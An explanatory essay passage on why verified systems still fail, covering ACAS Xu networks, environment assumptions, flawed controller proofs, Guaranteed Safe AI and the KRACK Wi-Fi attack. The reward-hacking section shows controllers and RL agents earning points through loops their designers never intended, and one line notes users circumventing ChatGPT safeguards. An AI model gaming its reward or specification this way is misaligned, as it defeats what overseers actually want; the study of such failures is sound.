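| No advisory | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The system advises "climb" at the first grid point and "descend" at the second, but gives no advisory halfway between them. Checking only the two grid points would not examine that choice. Jeannin and colleagues illustrate the same effect in two dimensions.

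A result about a finite model does carry over to a continuous system if the model is a sound abstraction. Each finite state must then stand for a whole cell of continuous states rather than a single point, and the model must meet three conditions:

- Every cell that contains a possible starting state counts as a starting state.
- If any continuous state in one cell can lead to a state in another, the model has a transition between those cells.
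- If any continuous state in a cell is bad, the whole cell counts as bad.

Every continuous run then has a matching run of cells. If no bad cell is reachable, no bad continuous state is reachable either. But a reachable bad cell does not prove that a bad continuous state is reachable, because the cells may allow runs that the real system does not have.

Engineers can sometimes check only the grid points if they add a safety margin. In the example, starting the intruder one foot higher makes it one foot higher when the aircraft pass, and every starting height between the two grid points is within 200 feet of one of them. If the aircraft passed more than 300 feet apart vertically at both grid points, they would therefore pass more than 100 feet apart for every starting height in between. They come within 167 feet, so a check that requires more than 300 feet would fail, as it should. A full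 check would also need margins for distance, speed and angle.

For the real table, Jeannin and colleagues proposed examining whole cells. If one advisory scores best at every corner of a cell, it also scores best everywhere inside, because interpolation gives the corners the same weights for every advisory. In other cells, different advisories may score best in different places. They suggested flagging a cell if an advisory that is unsafe somewhere in it could also score best somewhere in it, and then dividing that cell into smaller ones. They had not done this for the whole table by the time of the longer account, which calls their comparison a thorough test "but not a verification".

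### From a table to 45 neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns. Its five horizontal advisories are clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory, each with nearly 90 million states and taking up 944 megabytes. That is too much for many small aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of the tables. There is one network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

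These networks became a standard test for verification methods, but most of that work concerns a single call to a network. One typical property requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that such properties do not establish collision avoidance, because the turn may come too late for a slow aircraft or the next call may reverse it. In the terms used for the gate, these properties guarantee outputs, and guaranteeing effects also requires a model of how the aircraft move. Single-call properties remain in use. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) tests the same 45 networks on a requirement that the network not choose "clear of conflict".

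### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran put the networks in a closed loop with a model of the two aircraft. They counted any state with less than 500 feet of horizontal separation, and no time left before the altitudes meet, as a collision state. They then searched backwards from all such states:

1. Divide the collision states into small boxes. The first attempt used 1,267,200.
2. For each box, calculate the exact set of states the aircraft could have been in one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
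3. Run the networks on that earlier set, and keep only the parts in which they would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat from the parts that remain. If one lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete path to a collision. If nothing remains, no path leads to that box.

Step 3 would require running the networks infinitely many times, so Bak and Tran changed the system to round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before it calls a network. Each earlier set then contains only finitely many inputs to try. The method works for networks of any size or design because it only needs to run them.

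The assumptions favored the system: perfect sensors, a drone that followed every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even so, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounters without rounding still led to collisions. In one of them, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving away from its path, and the networks command a turn that takes the drone back into that path. The assumptions rule out faulty sensors and a slow response as explanations, which makes the result more convincing.

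The same assumptions weaken a proof of safety. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But they found a collision in the original system just below that range, at 964.1 feet per second. Random simulation would probably have missed it. In encounters where the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging vertically, batches of 1.5 million simulations averaged 0.07 collisions each, and none of the 150 million simulations produced a collision with the drone flying faster than 343 feet per second.

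The proof of safety applies only to the rounded system, and Bak and Tran state that it does not show that the original is safe. Two nearby states that round to the same input receive the same advisory in the rounded system but may receive different advisories in the original. An engineer could remove this gap by building the rounding into the drone, so that the proof covers the system that flies.

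The analysis also divides time into steps, checking for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, cross the 1,000-foot zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods can cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets of states.

### Exact copies of the table

Boniol and colleagues tested how well five of the 45 networks reproduce the tables. The networks matched the tables at 92 to 99 percent of the points where the table's entry is "clear of conflict", but at only 57 to 70 percent of the points where it is a turn. Average accuracy is still high because most points require no action.

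They then stored the tables as binary decision diagrams, which symbolic model checkers also use to represent sets of states. Each diagram takes only 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes and gives the same advisory as its table at every grid point. This made it practical to check the tables against ten properties that earlier researchers had verified on some of the networks. Four of the ten fail on at least one table, so a property proved for a network may not hold for the table it approximates.

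The diagrams store only the winning advisory, not the scores. They suit a system that rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point, as Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu doing, but a system that interpolates between grid points needs the scores.

Another approach keeps the networks and corrects their errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran networks on every grid point of two simplified, open-source systems and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. The horizontal system has 40 subsystems with 53,792 grid points each, and the vertical system has nine with 4,053,465 each. The corrected system checks for a stored correction first and uses the network's advisory only if there is none, so it matches the original table at every grid point.

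Christensen and colleagues distinguish this check at grid points from an earlier design that established agreement across continuous boxes of states. Checking the grid points is enough if the system rounds its inputs to the grid. If it passes unrounded inputs to the network, the check does not cover states between those points. In either case, the guarantee is that the system copies the table, and run 13 showed that a table can contain bad advice.

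### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Proofs about neural networks can also fail because of arithmetic. Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but the computer is finite and stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Most programs use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In a common 64-bit format, the answer is 0 if the computer works from left to right and rounds down, but 1 if it subtracts first. The paper discusses this as a problem for networks in actual use, where the hardware may not follow the order that the verifier assumed.

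Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such errors can make a proof wrong in practice. A verifier designed to settle every case had certified that a network trained by others was robust to small changes in the input, but Jia and Rinard found violations of that guarantee. These involved inputs they had constructed for the purpose, whereas *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found violations starting from unaltered test images.

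Jia and Rinard recommend modelling rounding either exactly or conservatively. A conservative verifier can replace each number with an interval that is certain to contain whatever the computer calculates. Exact modelling requires knowing every operation and its order. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the usual file formats for networks leave out too much of this detail, so the few studies that attempt exact modelling verify a program, usually in C, instead of the abstract network. Bak and Tran's method avoids errors in reasoning about the networks because it runs them, but its result applies to a drone only if the drone's computer produces the same outputs.

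## Assumptions about the environment

Premise 4 is that the environment behaves as the check assumed. Engineers cannot determine whether this is true by examining the device. For example, the ACAS X proofs assumed that pilots comply promptly, and nothing in the score table shows whether they will.

In the 1990s, the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave described a form of argument that makes such assumptions explicit. It has three parts:

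- The requirement, R, describes what people want to be true in the environment.
- The domain assumptions, K, describe how the environment behaves, whichever controller someone installs in it.
- The specification, S, describes what the controller must do. It mentions only the readings that the controller receives and the signals that it sends.

The argument succeeds if K and S together entail R (K, S ⊢ R). Since S is a guarantee about outputs and R is one about effects, K has to contain every assumption needed to derive R from S.

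### A person below the beam

For the gate, let R be that the gate never moves shut while a person is in the gateway. S is the property that the search proved: the controller never sends "drive shut" when the beam reads blocked. Four domain assumptions connect them:

- K1: Anyone in the gateway breaks the beam.
- K2: The sensor reads blocked whenever something breaks the beam.
- K3: The gate moves shut only while the controller is sending "drive shut".
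- K4: Nobody enters the gateway between one reading and the next.

Suppose a person is in the gateway at some moment. By K4, the person was already there at the last reading. By K1 and K2, that reading was blocked, so by S the controller is not sending "drive shut". By K3, the gate is not moving shut, and R follows.

Suppose the beam crosses the gateway 60 centimetres above the ground, and a child crawls in, never rising above 40 centimetres, so the beam reads clear. If somebody presses the button while the gate is open, the controller goes through cases 10 and 13 and drives the gate shut for four seconds with the child in its path. S is still true and the derivation is still valid, but K1 is false, and R fails in this run.

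Studying the sixteen rows further would not reveal the problem, because the controller's state does not include the child's height. If the owner added a second beam at 15 centimetres, K1 would become "anyone in the gateway breaks at least one of the two beams", which is true of more people but is still an assumption. Writing the assumptions out separately also shows how to test each one. The owner could largely check K1 with a tape measure, but K4 depends on how people behave around a moving gate.

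### Behavior that the model leaves out

A proof can be correct and still rest on a bad model of the environment. The most familiar flaw is that the model omits something that happens. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives two examples involving traffic lights. Some lights detect waiting vehicles with metal detectors under the road, and a bicycle may contain too little metal to trigger them. Smith also saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the cross-traffic got a green light, because the system allowed only enough time for faster vehicles.

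A permissive model of the environment is less likely to omit behavior that can really occur, but it still has to exclude some behavior, and someone has to decide which. If an obstacle can appear directly in front of a moving car, for example, no controller is safe and every check fails.

*Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen and Jiang, 2021) describes a method meant to make that decision easier. Experts in a field tend to write environment models that are realistic but too narrow, while verification specialists write broad ones whose counterexamples the experts cannot interpret. The method starts from the experts' models and widens them automatically. For example, if an event happens after 5 to 10 seconds in one model, a wider model might allow 2 to 20. A model checker tries the widest model first. If the property fails there, it tries narrower ones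 to find the most specific circumstances in which the failure still occurs. Sometimes none of the experts' original models include these circumstances, and the experts must then work out what they would mean in reality.

The paper's example is a self-driving car at a crossing with a traffic light and one pedestrian. It expands the model of the pedestrian to include more possible behaviors, but keeps the model of the light unchanged because the light varies so little. A proof in that model would not cover a broken light.

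For environments that contain people, *Pareto-Rational Verification* proposes describing what the people want instead of everything they might do. The verifier then considers only runs in which the environment could not have achieved a further objective without giving up another. At a junction, these objectives might include that the other cars cross without accidents. This rules out absurd behavior, such as drivers crashing on purpose, without a detailed model of driving. But it also rules out drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, because they fail at objectives they could have achieved, and these are the drivers a safety engineer worries about most.

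### Assumptions that remove the faulty runs

An environment model can also be so restrictive that the search misses a fault in the controller. The typing error in row 15 makes the gate controller drive the gate shut when the mode is closing and the beam reads blocked. Suppose an engineer assumes that people keep clear of a moving gate, so that a clear beam stays clear until the gate stops. The controller enters closing mode only from case 10, where the beam is clear, so under this assumption the beam is still clear at the next reading. The search reaches cases 1 to 14 but never 15 or 16, so it finds no banned state and the faulty controller passes.

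*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can happen with a self-driving car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. In each cycle, ordinary driving software requests an acceleration, and a safety controller either passes the request on or brakes as hard as it can. The safety controller is seriously flawed because it checks only that the car cannot reach the obstacle during the current cycle, not whether the car could still stop afterwards. KeYmaera X, the successor to the program that checked the ACAS X proofs, nevertheless proved the car safe in two models.

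One of these models contains two assumptions about distance:

- The obstacle is always at least the car's braking distance away.
- The driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further than its braking distance in one cycle.

Together, these assumptions guarantee that the car does not pass the obstacle in any cycle, whatever the safety controller does. The proof still holds without the safety controller, so it is no evidence that the controller works. Selvaraj and colleagues call such a controller unchallenged. In fact, the car never moves in this model, because it starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, and the second assumption therefore forbids any forward acceleration.

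In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so the model has no runs and every property holds of it. Engineers can guard against this by proving that at least one run exists and meets the requirement. That precaution would not have helped here, because a car that stands still forever meets the requirement. Selvaraj and colleagues recommend a stricter test, which is to remove the controller from the model and prove that something can then go wrong. For the gate, it would be enough to print the cases the search never visited and ask why they include 15 and 16.

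### An obstacle that moves out of the way

The other model drops the assumption about the driving software's requests, so the car can move and the faulty controller can do harm. The proof still succeeds because the modelled obstacle gets out of the way.

Selvaraj and colleagues illustrate this with a car that starts at rest, one metre from the obstacle. A cycle lasts one second, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², and normal braking is 3 m/s². The driving software requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². Even at the maximum, the car would travel only one metre in this cycle, so the safety controller passes the request on. A second later, the car has travelled 0.9 metres and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 1.8²/(2 × 3) = 0.54 metres to stop, but only 0.1 metres remain. Stopping in that distance would require braking at more than 16 m/s², over one and a half times the acceleration due to gravity.

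A real stationary obstacle would still be at one metre, and the car would hit it. In the model, the environment sets the obstacle's position afresh in each cycle, subject to the assumption that the car can still brake in time. The old position no longer satisfies this assumption. The logic that KeYmaera X uses discards runs that fail such a test instead of counting them as violations. The proof therefore covers only runs in which the obstacle has jumped from one metre to 1.44 metres or beyond.

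The assumption looks reasonable, since no controller can stop for an obstacle that appears at the bumper. But it depends on the car's speed and position, which the controller affects, so the controller can make it false by driving badly, even if the obstacle has not moved.

Selvaraj and colleagues repair the proof by changing the set of states it relies on. As with the busy beaver deciders, no step may lead out of this set. The original set contained every state in which the car had not yet passed the obstacle. The new one contains only states in which the car can still stop, so the obstacle is always allowed to stay where it is. The faulty controller can take the car out of this set, so its proof now fails. A corrected controller passes. It accepts a request only if there is room for a full cycle at maximum acceleration and for stopping afterwards. In the example this takes 1.67 metres,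 so the controller brakes.

### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

The same fault appears when a program designs the controller. In reactive synthesis, engineers write down assumptions A and guarantees G, and a program searches for a controller that satisfies A → G on every run, meaning that the guarantees hold if the assumptions do. Because A → G is false only when A is true and G is false, a controller can satisfy it by achieving G or by making A false.

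Suppose a car has stopped in an open gateway, and engineers want a controller that will shut the gate. They assume that the car eventually leaves (A = ◇ clear) and require that the gate eventually shuts fully (G = ◇ shut). The car can leave only while the gate is open. If the controller closes the gate too early, the gate presses against the car and traps it.

| Controller | What happens | A | G | A → G |
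|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a clear gateway, then shuts the gate | The driver leaves and the gate shuts | true | true | true |
| Waits for a clear gateway, then shuts the gate | The driver never leaves | false | false | true |
| Drives the gate shut at once and keeps pushing | The gate traps the car, which can never leave | false | false | true |

Both controllers satisfy the formula on every run, so a synthesis program may return either. The pushing controller is simpler because it needs no sensor.

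Engineers could forbid this trick by adding a guarantee that the gate never pushes against a car, but they would have to anticipate every such trick. As a general remedy, *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) proposes requiring that the environment can still fulfil its assumptions, whatever has happened so far. The waiting controller meets this requirement because the driver can leave at any time, but the pushing controller violates it as soon as it has trapped the car. For a widely used class of specifications, the paper's algorithm finds controllers that meet the requirement, and its running time grows no faster than that of the usual method.

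A friendly controller can still behave badly. For example, a controller that traps the car for a week and then releases it counts as friendly, because the driver can eventually leave. Selvaraj and colleagues report that a 2014 comparison by Bloem, Ehlers and others concluded that no existing approach solved the problem completely.

### Smith's argument that proofs stop at the model

Each of these failures involves a particular bad model, but Smith argues that the difficulty is general, and begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials assessing the threat doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The station was picking up its own radar signals reflected from the rising moon.

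Would a proof that the warning program was correct have prevented this? Smith's answer is no, for these reasons:

1. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world.
2. A proof of correctness shows that anything that follows the program also satisfies the specification. It establishes that two descriptions agree, which Smith would call "relative consistency" instead of correctness.
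3. Every model leaves things out, and has to, because a model that included everything would be useless. The computer, however, acts on the real world, with everything the model left out.
4. Mathematicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but nobody has one of how models relate to the world.

The Thule program may have done exactly what its designers specified, based on a model that left out the moon. Smith adds that simulation has the same limitation, since a simulator is also built from a model. Confidence in a program comes mainly from using it in its real setting, where people can correct its failures, but a system for launching nuclear weapons within seconds can't be tested this way.

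Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* gives the best reply, accepting much of this argument but denying that it holds for every system. A description can leave things out without distorting what remains. For example, "My jacket is red" is true even though it omits the jacket's size. Models also cannot be our only access to the world, because then we could never tell whether a model resembled it, and it would make no sense to call something a model of a patient rather than of anything else. We can therefore sometimes describe the relevant part of the world directly in a specification. For a program that does pure mathematics, there is no gap between model and world.

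Ladkin also shows how a specification can make its dependence on uncertain parts explicit. It can include statements such as "if the pilot follows the manual, the aircraft does this" or "either the hardware has failed or the output is correct". These conditional statements are rigorous even though human behavior and hardware can't be fully predicted. They also help to locate faults. If a system meets the second statement but its output is wrong, the hardware has failed.

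Ladkin is right that Smith's conclusion is too sweeping. The checkers proof, for example, leaves no gap between the model and the game. Where there is a gap, a proof can still establish facts about the world conditionally. If K1 to K4 are true of a real gate, the derivation establishes a fact about that gate, and people can often test such assumptions without a general theory of models. But Ladkin concedes that for drug dispensers and missile warning systems, there may be no way to establish precisely that the requirements match what people intend. For Thule, a careful specification would have had to include an assumption such as "only missiles return echoes of this kind". An astronomer who read that assumption could have objected to it, but the proof would not have revealed that it was false.

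### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to extend such proofs to advanced AI makes the environment model one of its central components. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers equip an AI system with three things:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world.
- A safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable.
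- A verifier, which produces a proof or other guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

This is C‖E ⊨ φ with a much larger environment model E. The guarantee may be weaker than a proof about every run, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation.

The proposal addresses premise 4. Its world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include more possibilities than can actually occur. It should also distinguish uncertainty that people can express as probabilities from uncertainty for which they have no trustworthy probabilities.

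Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot support the confidence that powerful AI will require. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also depend on assumptions about the environment. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably low, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. Human drivers may become more aggressive once they learn that such cars give way. A model-based guarantee at least has to include explicit assumptions about how those drivers behave.

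*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of work among its research directions but notes that suitable world models are still hard to construct.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that strong guarantees of this kind are out of reach for the threats that matter most. Engineers used exhaustive checking on a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the check covered errors in the design, not the landing itself. The gap between what is checked and what happens in the world would be larger for AI. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful would require predicting what an arbitrary sequence does to a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.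 Even a perfect simulator would need data about the body's initial state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

A commenter replied that Dickson attacks an easier target than the actual proposals, because proving that a machine cannot synthesize certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a body. This is a good reply for that narrower guarantee, which concerns outputs rather than effects and requires only comparing sequences. However, the guarantee does not cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest the broader goal that Dickson criticizes, proving that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit, and this does require modeling harm.

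In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that a world model only moves the problem, because developers would still have to convince everyone that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. The talk also describes the weights of even small language models as far too large for verification tools.

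Moving the problem can still be worthwhile. With K1 to K4 written down, people know that these four statements are enough and can look for a counterexample to each. An informal threat analysis also depends on beliefs about the world, but it does not establish that those beliefs suffice. A world model also does not have to be accurate in every detail, as long as it is permissive enough. The remaining objection is that somebody must know that the model leaves out nothing relevant. This may be feasible for a gate, but nobody knows how to do it for an AI that talks to millions of people.

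Learning the world model from data does not remove this difficulty. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a learned world model is safe to use, because errors at any stage can lead to unsafe decisions. A model can be right in 99.9 percent of ordinary situations and wrong in exactly the ones a controller steers toward because the model predicts good results there. The faulty car controller passed its check in much the same way.

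### The program in 2026

Dalrymple went on to direct a program called Safeguarded AI at the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The program originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

The program has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the program cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the required abilities. In the program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for that work has gone to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the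 program now concentrates on making society more resilient. The tools are fully funded, and the program ends in late 2027.

The first applications of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. A firewall is a sensible place to begin because much of its environment consists of data packets, and a model can account for every possible packet. Under one call for proposals, the programme funds some teams to build verified components and another to attack them, which tests the assumptions as well as the proofs.

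Ammann wants the tools to use a common mathematical language for models that combine software, physical motion and chance, without requiring a finite or discrete state space. The plan also acknowledges two of the critics' points. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine. Someone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. Dickson had raised this problem, which belongs to premise 3.

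*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies on verifying plans made by language model agents. No approach was at once sound, complete, scalable, connected to what the plans mean in the world, and compatible with useful work. Only monitoring during operation was used in production, and its guarantees extend one or a few steps ahead.

Ammann's plan also includes monitoring. While a system runs, software would compare incoming observations with the environment model and raise an alarm if they disagree. This could catch many false assumptions that nobody noticed in advance, provided the alarm comes while a safe action is still available. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that the alarm would come too late for the faulty car controller, because a monitor would not detect that the obstacle had stayed in place until the car had only 0.1 metres left to stop.

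## When the checked property is not the one that matters

Premise 5 is that the checked property rules out harm. The ban on driving the gate shut does not rule out harm, because an opening gate can still crush a hand. Whether a property rules out harm depends on what people want from the gate, and the list of states doesn't include that.

The choice of property matters even more when a program designs the controller. In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function that gives points for certain steps, and a program searches for the behavior that earns the most points. The reward function serves as a specification.

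### A gate that earns points for closing

Suppose a simpler gate has three states: open, half open and shut. In each interval the controller can drive it open, drive it shut or stop it. A drive signal moves the gate by half its travel unless it is already at that end. No one passes through, and the gate never sticks. There are nine combinations of state and signal, each with one known result.

The designer wants the gate to end up shut, so she gives the controller 1 point each time the gate moves from half open to shut, and nothing for any other step. A point earned after n intervals is worth 0.9^n, a standard form of discounting that keeps the total finite.

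A policy is a rule that fixes what the controller does in each state. Three signals in three states allow 27 policies, few enough to try them all, but a short calculation also finds the best one. It drives the gate shut from open or half open, and when the gate is shut, it drives it half open again. Let V be the total that this policy earns from a given state onwards:

- V(half open) = 1 + 0.9 × V(shut)
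- V(shut) = 0.9 × V(half open)
- V(open) = 0.9 × V(half open)

Substituting the second line into the first gives V(half open) = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, and the other two values are about 4.74. If the controller left a shut gate alone for one interval and then returned to the policy, it would earn 0.9 × 4.74, or about 4.26, rather than 4.74. Every other single change of signal also lowers the total, which proves the policy optimal.

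The optimal controller therefore alternates forever between shutting the gate and opening it halfway, with nobody there. The table compares this controller with two other policies. The table's last column uses a reward closer to what the designer meant, which gives 1 point for each interval that begins with the gate shut.

| Policy, starting with the gate open | Points for finished closings | Points for time spent shut |
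|---|---|---|
| Leave the gate open | 0 | 0 |
| Shut it and stop | 0.90 | 8.10 |
| Shut it, half open it, shut it again, for ever | 4.74 | 4.26 |

Everything about this gate is known, so listing more states cannot help. The loop appears in the list, but recognizing it as a fault requires knowing what a gate is for. The designer could remove the loop by rewarding time spent shut instead, but in a model with visitors, that reward would favor a controller that never lets anyone in.

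Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. In 2017, DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based test environments. Each gave the agent a reward and kept a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one, the agent could earn points by stepping back and forth over a single checkpoint, much as the gate does.

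### When one reward can stand in for another

The table suggests a general question. If designers can't write down the reward they really care about, when can they safely optimize a substitute? Skalse and colleagues answer it for environments with finitely many states and actions. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

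J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. In other words, the rewards rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. The last two rows of the gate's table are such a pair. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising one can never lower the other. Ties are allowed, so one reward may be indifferent where the other has a preference.

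The answer depends on the set of policies.

- **All stochastic policies.** These may choose their actions at random, with any probabilities. Two rewards are unhackable over this set only if one of them gives every policy the same total, or if both rank all policies in exactly the same order.
- **A finite set of policies.** Take any reward, and any finite set in which at least two policies differ in how often they are expected to take some action in some state. There is always a second reward that is unhackable with the first, ranks the policies differently and does not give them all the same total.

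A finite problem has a finite number of deterministic policies, such as the gate's 27. Skalse and colleagues mention only constant rewards in their abstract, but their theorem also allows two rewards that rank all policies in the same order.

The reason is geometric. A policy's expected total reward is a sum over all states and actions. Each term multiplies the reward for taking an action in a state by how often the policy is expected to take it there, with later visits discounted. Each policy therefore corresponds to a point whose coordinates are these discounted visit counts. A reward function defines a direction, and a policy scores higher the further its point lies in that direction.

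The points representing stochastic policies fill a solid region, because a small change in a policy's probabilities can move its point slightly in any direction the environment permits. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step from a point inside the region raises the first reward and lowers the second. That step ends at another available policy, so the pair is hackable. The argument fails only if the rewards point in the same direction or one of them gives every policy the same value.

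Because a finite set of policies has gaps between its points, one can gradually turn the direction of the first reward until two policies it ranked differently become tied, without reversing the order of any pair. The new reward may also break some of the old ties.

In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot just chooses which rooms to clean, it has eight policies, and the two rewards are unhackable. If the robot's reward counted only the attic, the two rewards would be hackable, because the robot would prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would prefer the reverse.

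Even the first reward fails once the robot may act randomly. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic. The owner values the first at 1.5 and the second at 1, but the robot's reward gives them 0.5 and 1, which reverses their order. Skalse and colleagues prove that such cases remain even if designers consider only policies that score close to the best, or only those that act almost deterministically, because both sets still contain a solid region.

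The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because one badly ranked pair of policies makes two rewards hackable even if no training process would ever move between them. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. A dishwashing robot's reward ranks a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty below one that only washes the dishes, but there is no need to worry that training will produce the first policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points, and report that in experiments by Pan and others, hacking occurred with five of nine deliberately flawed rewards. A guarantee can also be useful when it covers a narrower set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the one that is optimal for it and a reference policy. This covers the start and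 end of training but none of the policies in between.

For a system with a fully enumerated state space, the theorem means that a proof of optimality applies to the reward as written. It extends to what people want only if that reward and their preferences agree on every comparison that matters, which seldom happens by chance.

### The Wi-Fi handshake that was proved secure

Human engineers can also prove the wrong property. In 2017, Wi-Fi networks relied on a protocol called WPA2, and researchers had proved both of its main parts secure. That year, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it with the key reinstallation attack (KRACK), which contradicted neither proof.

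When a phone joins a network, it and the router first agree on a fresh key for the session. Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, describes this four-way handshake:

1. The router sends the phone a random number.
2. The phone picks its own random number and computes the session key from both numbers, a secret that it shares with the router, and the two devices' addresses. It sends its number to the router.
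3. The router computes the same key and sends a third message, which also contains a key for traffic to the whole group.
4. The phone sends a fourth message to confirm, and installs the session key. The router installs it when the confirmation arrives.

From then on, the phone encrypts each packet with the session key and a packet number. The number starts from its initial value when the phone installs the key and goes up by one with every packet. Together, the key and the number determine the keystream, a string of bits that the phone combines with the message bit by bit.

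A packet number must not occur twice with the same key, because the keystream would then repeat. Suppose the keystream is 0110. The message 1010 becomes 1100, since each 1 in the keystream flips a bit, and the message 0011 becomes 0101. The two encrypted messages differ in the first and last bits, just as the originals do, so an eavesdropper who has both and correctly guesses the first message can work out the second without the key.

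The attack makes packet numbers repeat. Radio messages often get lost, so a router that receives no confirmation sends the third message again. The attacker sets up a copy of the router with the same address on another channel. The copy relays messages between the real router and the phone but holds back the fourth, which is the phone's confirmation. By then the phone has installed the key and begun to send data. When the third message arrives again, the phone reinstalls the same key and resets the packet number, so it encrypts its next packets with keystream it has already used.

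An attacker could decrypt and replay packets under the most common form of encryption, and could also forge them under two other forms. Android 6.0 and a program that many Linux computers use for Wi-Fi were even more vulnerable. They installed an all-zero key, apparently because the standard suggested erasing the key from memory after first installing it. Windows and iOS resisted the attack on the four-way handshake because they violated the standard by rejecting the repeated message, but a similar attack on the group key still worked.

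### What the two proofs left out

*Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, recounts that five researchers analyzed the handshake in 2005. They proved that it produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. Other proofs established that the encryption is secure as long as no packet number repeats with the same key. Set side by side, the argument for the whole protocol needs three statements:

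| Statement | Status before 2017 |
|---|---|
| Only the phone and the router know the session key. | Proved |
| If no packet number repeats with the same key, messages stay secret. | Proved |
| No packet number repeats with the same key. | Nobody had proved it, and it was false |

Vanhoef confirms that the attack leaves the handshake's proved properties intact. The attacker never learns the session key and cannot impersonate either device in a handshake. The proof did not model when a device installs the key, so it could not rule out a device installing the same key twice. Users wanted their messages to stay secret, but the proof was about the secrecy of the key. The same gap can also be described as a false assumption about the encryption's environment, which includes the handshake.

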